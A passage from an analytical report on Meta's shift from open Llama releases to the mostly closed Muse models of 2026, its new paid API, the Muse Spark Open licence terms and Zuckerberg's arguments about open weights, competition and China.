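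The Wall Street Journal also reported on Avocado that month, based on an internal question-and-answer session with Wang and Chris Cox, Meta's head of product. Wang said the model was meant to excel at programming, according to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Meta preps "Mango" and "Avocado" AI models for 2026*. That would make the model easier to sell to developers, though Meta could also use it for its own engineering.

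If Bloomberg's sources were right, Meta was considering a larger change than the one Zuckerberg had described in July. Competition and safety are reasons not to publish weights, but a plan to charge for access would add a commercial reason, which OpenAI already had. It would also remove the premise of the 2024 letter, that Meta's business did not depend on selling access to its models. But Bloomberg had reported only that Avocado might be closed, and Meta had announced no such change by the end of the year. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) later reported that the first model from Wang's organisation, Muse Spark, was released as a closed model in April 2026.

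Quartz wrote that a closed Avocado would be a big reversal for Zuckerberg and quoted his complaint, in a 2024 conversation with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang, that platform owners had stopped him from building things. The quotation is weak evidence of a reversal because he was objecting to Meta's dependence on other companies' technology, and a closed model of its own would free Meta from that dependence just as well as an open one.

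Wagner and Griffin also report that TBD Lab was training Avocado partly by distilling other companies' open-weight models: Google's Gemma, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Alibaba's Qwen. Zuckerberg was right in 2024 to expect that other open models would be available anyway, and by late 2025 even OpenAI offered one. But Meta was now using its competitors' open models to build one that it might keep closed, and other companies could do the same with Llama.

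## The Muse models of 2026: closed, sold and partly reopened

Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from Wang's Superintelligence Labs, on 8 April 2026 and kept its weights private. The model powered Meta's AI assistant, and outside developers could use it only through a private API preview. Zuckerberg promised on Threads that the Muse family would include "new open source models", according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

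The new model was good but did not lead the field. AI Tool Briefing's *Meta's Muse Spark Drops* reports that it ranked fourth on the index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models independently. *Life After Llama* reports that it led on some health questions and some tasks that combine text with images, but was weaker at coding and agent tasks. Zuckerberg later told analysts that coding was the first kind of agent to find a large market. Meta had therefore closed a model that was weaker at the work developers were most willing to pay for.

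### The releases from July to October

Muse Spark 1.1 followed in July, and Meta sold access to it through a public API. On Meta's earnings call that month, Ross Sandler of Barclays said the model was close to the best available for its price but was at the cheaper, less capable end of the market. Zuckerberg replied that the models released so far were early steps and that Meta was training much larger ones.

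On 10 August Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters that can run on a personal computer. Its licence is Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the software with few conditions, so the complaints about Llama's licence do not apply to it. Nolan (2026) reports in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that Meta made Glimmer by distilling Muse Spark. Meta also said it would publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which Nolan calls Meta's most advanced model on the market at the time.

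Muse Spark 1.3 appeared on 2 September. Wang rated it above every Chinese model and, for coding, above OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. He put it on a par with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Constantin (2026) warns in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that such comparisons are hard to check. Meta had not decided whether to publish the weights of 1.3, but still planned to publish those of 1.2.

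Meta then released two models in one week. Going by the dates in AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open* (2026), it released Muse Wonder as a closed model on 12 October. Zuckerberg called it "our first frontier model" in Meta's quarterly results (Meta, 2026), published nine days later. Nathan Lambert, whom Goldman had quoted on Llama's popularity, ranks it behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks and level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. On 15 October Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters.

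Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, writes that Muse Spark Open is probably version 1.2 with extra safety training. He estimates that this training lowered its score on the Artificial Analysis index by about one point. He agrees with Meta that it is the strongest American open-weight model by a wide margin, but ranks it below the Chinese models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, which had been out for two or three months.

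| Model | Introduced (2026) | Weights | Standing at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 8 April | Private | Fourth on the Artificial Analysis index |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | July | Private | Good for its price, below the most capable |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | By 10 August | Private at first, then probably the basis of Muse Spark Open | Meta's best model at the time |
| Muse Glimmer | 10 August | Public, Apache 2.0 | Small model for personal computers |
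| Muse Spark 1.3 | 2 September | Private, with Meta undecided about release | Level with Claude Fable 5.1, in Wang's view |
| Muse Wonder | 12 October | Private | Among the top few models |
| Muse Spark Open | 15 October | Public, Muse Model License | Best American open-weight model, behind the best Chinese ones |

If Lambert is right about the open model's origin, Meta kept its August promise in just over nine weeks. But by then it had brought out two stronger models. Chen (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, describes the release as a reversal, which is fair for that model, but Meta did not return to its practice in the Llama years, when it normally published its best language model. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports that Wang told Bloomberg that Meta generally does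 not open-source its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons.

The release also bears on one reason Zuckerberg gave in July 2025 for withholding some models, that they were getting too large for outsiders to use. Muse Spark Open has twice as many weights as the largest Llama 3.1 model, but it uses only 42 billion of them, about 5 per cent, for each piece of text. A machine running it must hold the whole model in memory but does much less arithmetic than the total suggests. It can run on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Those computers are expensive, but a small company or a university group could buy them, so size alone is a poor reason for withholding a model built this way.

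### What Meta now sells

Meta probably opened its API to the public on or about 9 July 2026, the day it renamed the service the Meta Model API. Customers pay by usage, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Muse Spark (Meta AI)*. On the 29 July earnings call, Susan Li told analysts that Meta had launched the API "at a competitive price" and that the first results were encouraging. Meta had also put Muse Spark on OpenRouter, a marketplace for many companies' models, but only for US developers. Li expected to add more countries and to open the service to large businesses soon.

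The transcript of that call, Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), is the clearest evidence that the company's business changed. Li named two additional revenue streams, subscriptions and "monetizing our competitive models through an API". A year earlier, Zuckerberg had listed five ways AI could help the business, none of which was selling model access to developers. In 2026 he described a large opportunity to sell to businesses and put APIs first among the products.

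The subscription, Meta One, gives people and businesses extra tools and AI features in Meta's apps, and Zuckerberg planned several tiers and prices. Meta also offers agents that answer customers and complete sales for businesses, and more than a million businesses were using them each week. It charges for the agents through subscriptions and volume-based fees, but Zuckerberg wanted to move towards charging only when an agent gets results, as Meta's advertising system does. These products fit his 2024 argument, because a rival with the weights could build a similar agent but would not have WhatsApp to offer it in.

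Zuckerberg was also considering selling computing capacity. He said Meta was getting many offers for its computers at a significant premium over what it had paid, but he gave few details. Roytburg (2026), in *Meta stock drops 10% as free cash flow gets crushed*, treated his remarks as a hint at a cloud business. In 2023 Zuckerberg had told analysts that Meta was not planning to build a public cloud, and in 2025 Li had said the company was not really thinking about outside uses of its infrastructure.

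Advertising still brought in about 98 per cent of Meta's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, $59.4 billion of $60.8 billion. Other revenue from its apps reached $1 billion in a quarter for the first time, but Li attributed the growth mainly to paid messaging on WhatsApp and to subscriptions. If the API opened on 9 July, it was too late to affect those figures.

But the pressure to find new income had grown. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Meta's free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital spending, fell from $10.6 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to minus $2.1 billion in the same quarter of 2026. Quarterly capital spending rose from $19.4 billion to $34.9 billion over that period. In 2024 Zuckerberg had expected advertising to pay for the models and the models to improve the apps. In July 2026 Li, his chief financial officer,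 said that selling tools, API access or computing capacity would "help us fund our buildout more efficiently".

On the October call, Zuckerberg discussed a personal agent for consumers, also called Muse. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had opened accounts since the agent's launch in August. *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 东方财富网, reports that Zuckerberg planned to make the agent use computing ten times more efficiently within a year and thought it could be very profitable within several years. He may therefore expect more from the agent than from developers.

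The 2024 letter said that selling access to models is not Meta's business model, which is still true in the sense that Meta makes most of its money elsewhere. But Zuckerberg used this premise to argue that releasing weights threatened no sales. Meta has had such sales since July 2026, so a release could now cost it revenue, though perhaps not much.

### Whether open weights hurt the API

Sandler asked Zuckerberg on the July call how a return to open source would fit with making money from models. Zuckerberg said that open source was good for the world and brought outside improvements to Meta's technology, which was one of his arguments from 2024. He did not say that Meta had no revenue from selling access to lose. He added that Meta had always planned a mix of open and closed models and was "not dogmatic about this".

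He made a new argument in reply to the next analyst, Ken Gawrelski of Wells Fargo. Open models do not "take away from the API opportunity", he said, because someone still has to run them, and a company that has the computers and runs models efficiently has an advantage. This is reasonable, since few customers want to run an 816-billion-parameter model themselves, and many would rather pay Meta or another host to do it.

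But it is hard to reconcile with his statement earlier on the same call that selling intelligence would continue to earn a significantly higher margin than selling computing power. Suppose, using invented figures, that it costs Meta $1 to process a certain amount of text, and that customers will pay $3 because no other company has the model. Meta earns $2. If Meta then publishes the weights, other hosts with similar machines can offer the same model, and competition might push the price down to $1.20. Meta would then earn 20 cents, roughly what it would get for renting out the machine. Releasing the model would therefore cost Meta most of the extra margin it earns from selling intelligence.

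Meta can avoid most of that loss by publishing a model only when it has a better one to sell. It did this in October, when anyone could run Muse Spark Open but customers who wanted the better Muse Wonder had to go to Meta. Avoiding the loss may or may not have been its reason.

### The Muse Spark Open licence

Meta published Muse Spark Open under a new Muse Model License, with what it called "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free. According to Lambert, a company that deploys the model needs a separate agreement with Meta if its whole business earns more than $20 million a month. Companies must also display "Built with Muse" on products that use the model and accept Meta's rules on acceptable use. Lambert adds that the licence permits internal research and applications.

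The revenue threshold, equivalent to $240 million a year, covers many more companies than Llama's limit of 700 million monthly users. A specialist host that earns $30 million a month, only $2 million of it from Muse Spark Open, needs an agreement with Meta, though it could have resold Llama without paying. Lambert says other developers of open models are adopting similar thresholds to get a share of what hosts earn from reselling their models.

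Meta named seven companies that offered Muse Spark Open through their own APIs on the first day, including Groq, Together AI and Fireworks AI. It did not say in its announcement which of them pay. The new threshold lets Meta seek payment from medium-sized hosts, whose competition had limited what it could earn from Llama. It also reduces the cost of releasing the weights, because Meta may still receive part of the price when a customer leaves its API for another host.

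How much Meta collects will depend on enforcement. Lambert expects many companies to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only the worst violations. He points out that no court has tested the licence. He also thinks Meta is taking an unnecessary risk, because complicated terms could put off the developers it wants to win back.

### The August essay

On the day Meta released Glimmer, Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay whose central argument was about power. He warned that the outcome would be worse for everyone else if a few people, companies or governments controlled superintelligence, or if AI itself did, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026). He wrote that most other labs were building AI for companies, governments and other institutions, and that if those labs led, they would tip the balance of power towards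 those institutions. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* quotes his description of "balance of power as the foundation of safety". The essay extends his 2024 argument that the greater danger was an untrustworthy organisation with far stronger AI than anyone else.

He also cited competition with China, whose open models had come close to the American frontier. Nolan quotes him as opposing restrictions on foreign open-source models and calling instead for American ones to be "the best globally". He wanted the government to remove obstacles for American developers, including limits on training data, and to speed up the building of power supplies and infrastructure.

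One of those obstacles was the campaign against distillation. The Trump administration had promised to stop Chinese companies from distilling American models, and Anthropic had accused DeepSeek of doing it. Zuckerberg defended the practice, writing that "you can learn from anything you can observe". Meta had an interest in that principle, since it had reportedly trained Avocado partly on other companies' models. But Lambert says the terms of Meta's Muse licence extend to the model's outputs, so developers cannot be sure they may safely train other models on them.

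If distillation is legitimate, keeping weights private also protects a developer less, because competitors can buy access to a closed model and train their own models on its answers. But these copies are usually imperfect and take time to produce, so Meta would still gain something by keeping Wonder closed.

These arguments concern what is good for society and for the United States, and they apply most strongly to the most powerful models. Two months later, Meta kept its own most powerful model closed. Kitson contrasts that decision with Zuckerberg's suggestion on the Sources podcast that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their strongest models secret. The two are compatible if by "secret" he meant models that the public cannot use at all, since Meta launched Wonder to the public. But people who use Wonder through Meta depend on Meta, and the essay argued for open source on the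 grounds that people should not have to depend on a few companies.

### Why Meta opens some models and not others

Zuckerberg gave Sandler a practical reason for the closed models of early 2026. He said an open model takes more work because outsiders will use it for many purposes and it has to be good at all of them, while a model for Meta's own products can be uneven. He had wanted the new lab to be free to build the most intelligent models it could. This explanation fits Muse Spark, which was uneven and came from a lab less than a year old, but it fits Wonder less well, because Meta launched Wonder as a finished frontier model. Zuckerberg also said that Meta would return to open releases soon, and it did twelve days later.

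Safety probably explains some of the delay. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra training because a downloaded model lacks the filters Meta can put around its own service, and the company said the model met the release thresholds in its internal risk framework. This is evidence of a real safety process. But Meta would have to say that Wonder had failed those thresholds to show that safety kept it closed, and Wang's reported remark about security and performance is much vaguer.

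Competition and sales together explain more. In 2024 Zuckerberg said that releasing Llama gave away little because comparable open models were available. In July 2026 he told Gawrelski that open models were "not as strong as the frontier models". By his 2024 reasoning, publishing Muse Spark Open gave rivals little, since they could already download better Chinese models, but publishing Wonder would have given them something they could not get free elsewhere. Meta would also have lost its best API product. The sceptics of 2024 had predicted that Meta would find openness less appealing if it caught up. Wonder fits that prediction, but the first Muse Spark fits it less well, because Meta closed that model while it was still behind.

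Nolan suggests that Meta went back to releasing weights to regain momentum and to have a political argument for support from users and the government. Without Muse Spark Open and Beam, a model from the American company Reflection, more than twenty Chinese open-weight models would be better than the best Western one, by Lambert's count. He also finds that developers adopt Western open models far more readily than Chinese ones of similar size and quality. Meta could therefore win many users with a model some way behind the frontier, and could present it in Washington as an answer to China. Wang has said he expects open-source AI to dominate the industry and wants its centre of gravity to stay in the United States.

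European regulation gives Meta a smaller incentive to release models openly. The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties, and Kitson sees Meta's strategy as consistent with that. But Constantin points out that the exemption does not cover models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Glimmer is small and has a standard open-source licence, so it could plausibly qualify. Muse Spark Open is much larger and has commercial restrictions, so Meta is unlikely to have released it to gain the exemption.
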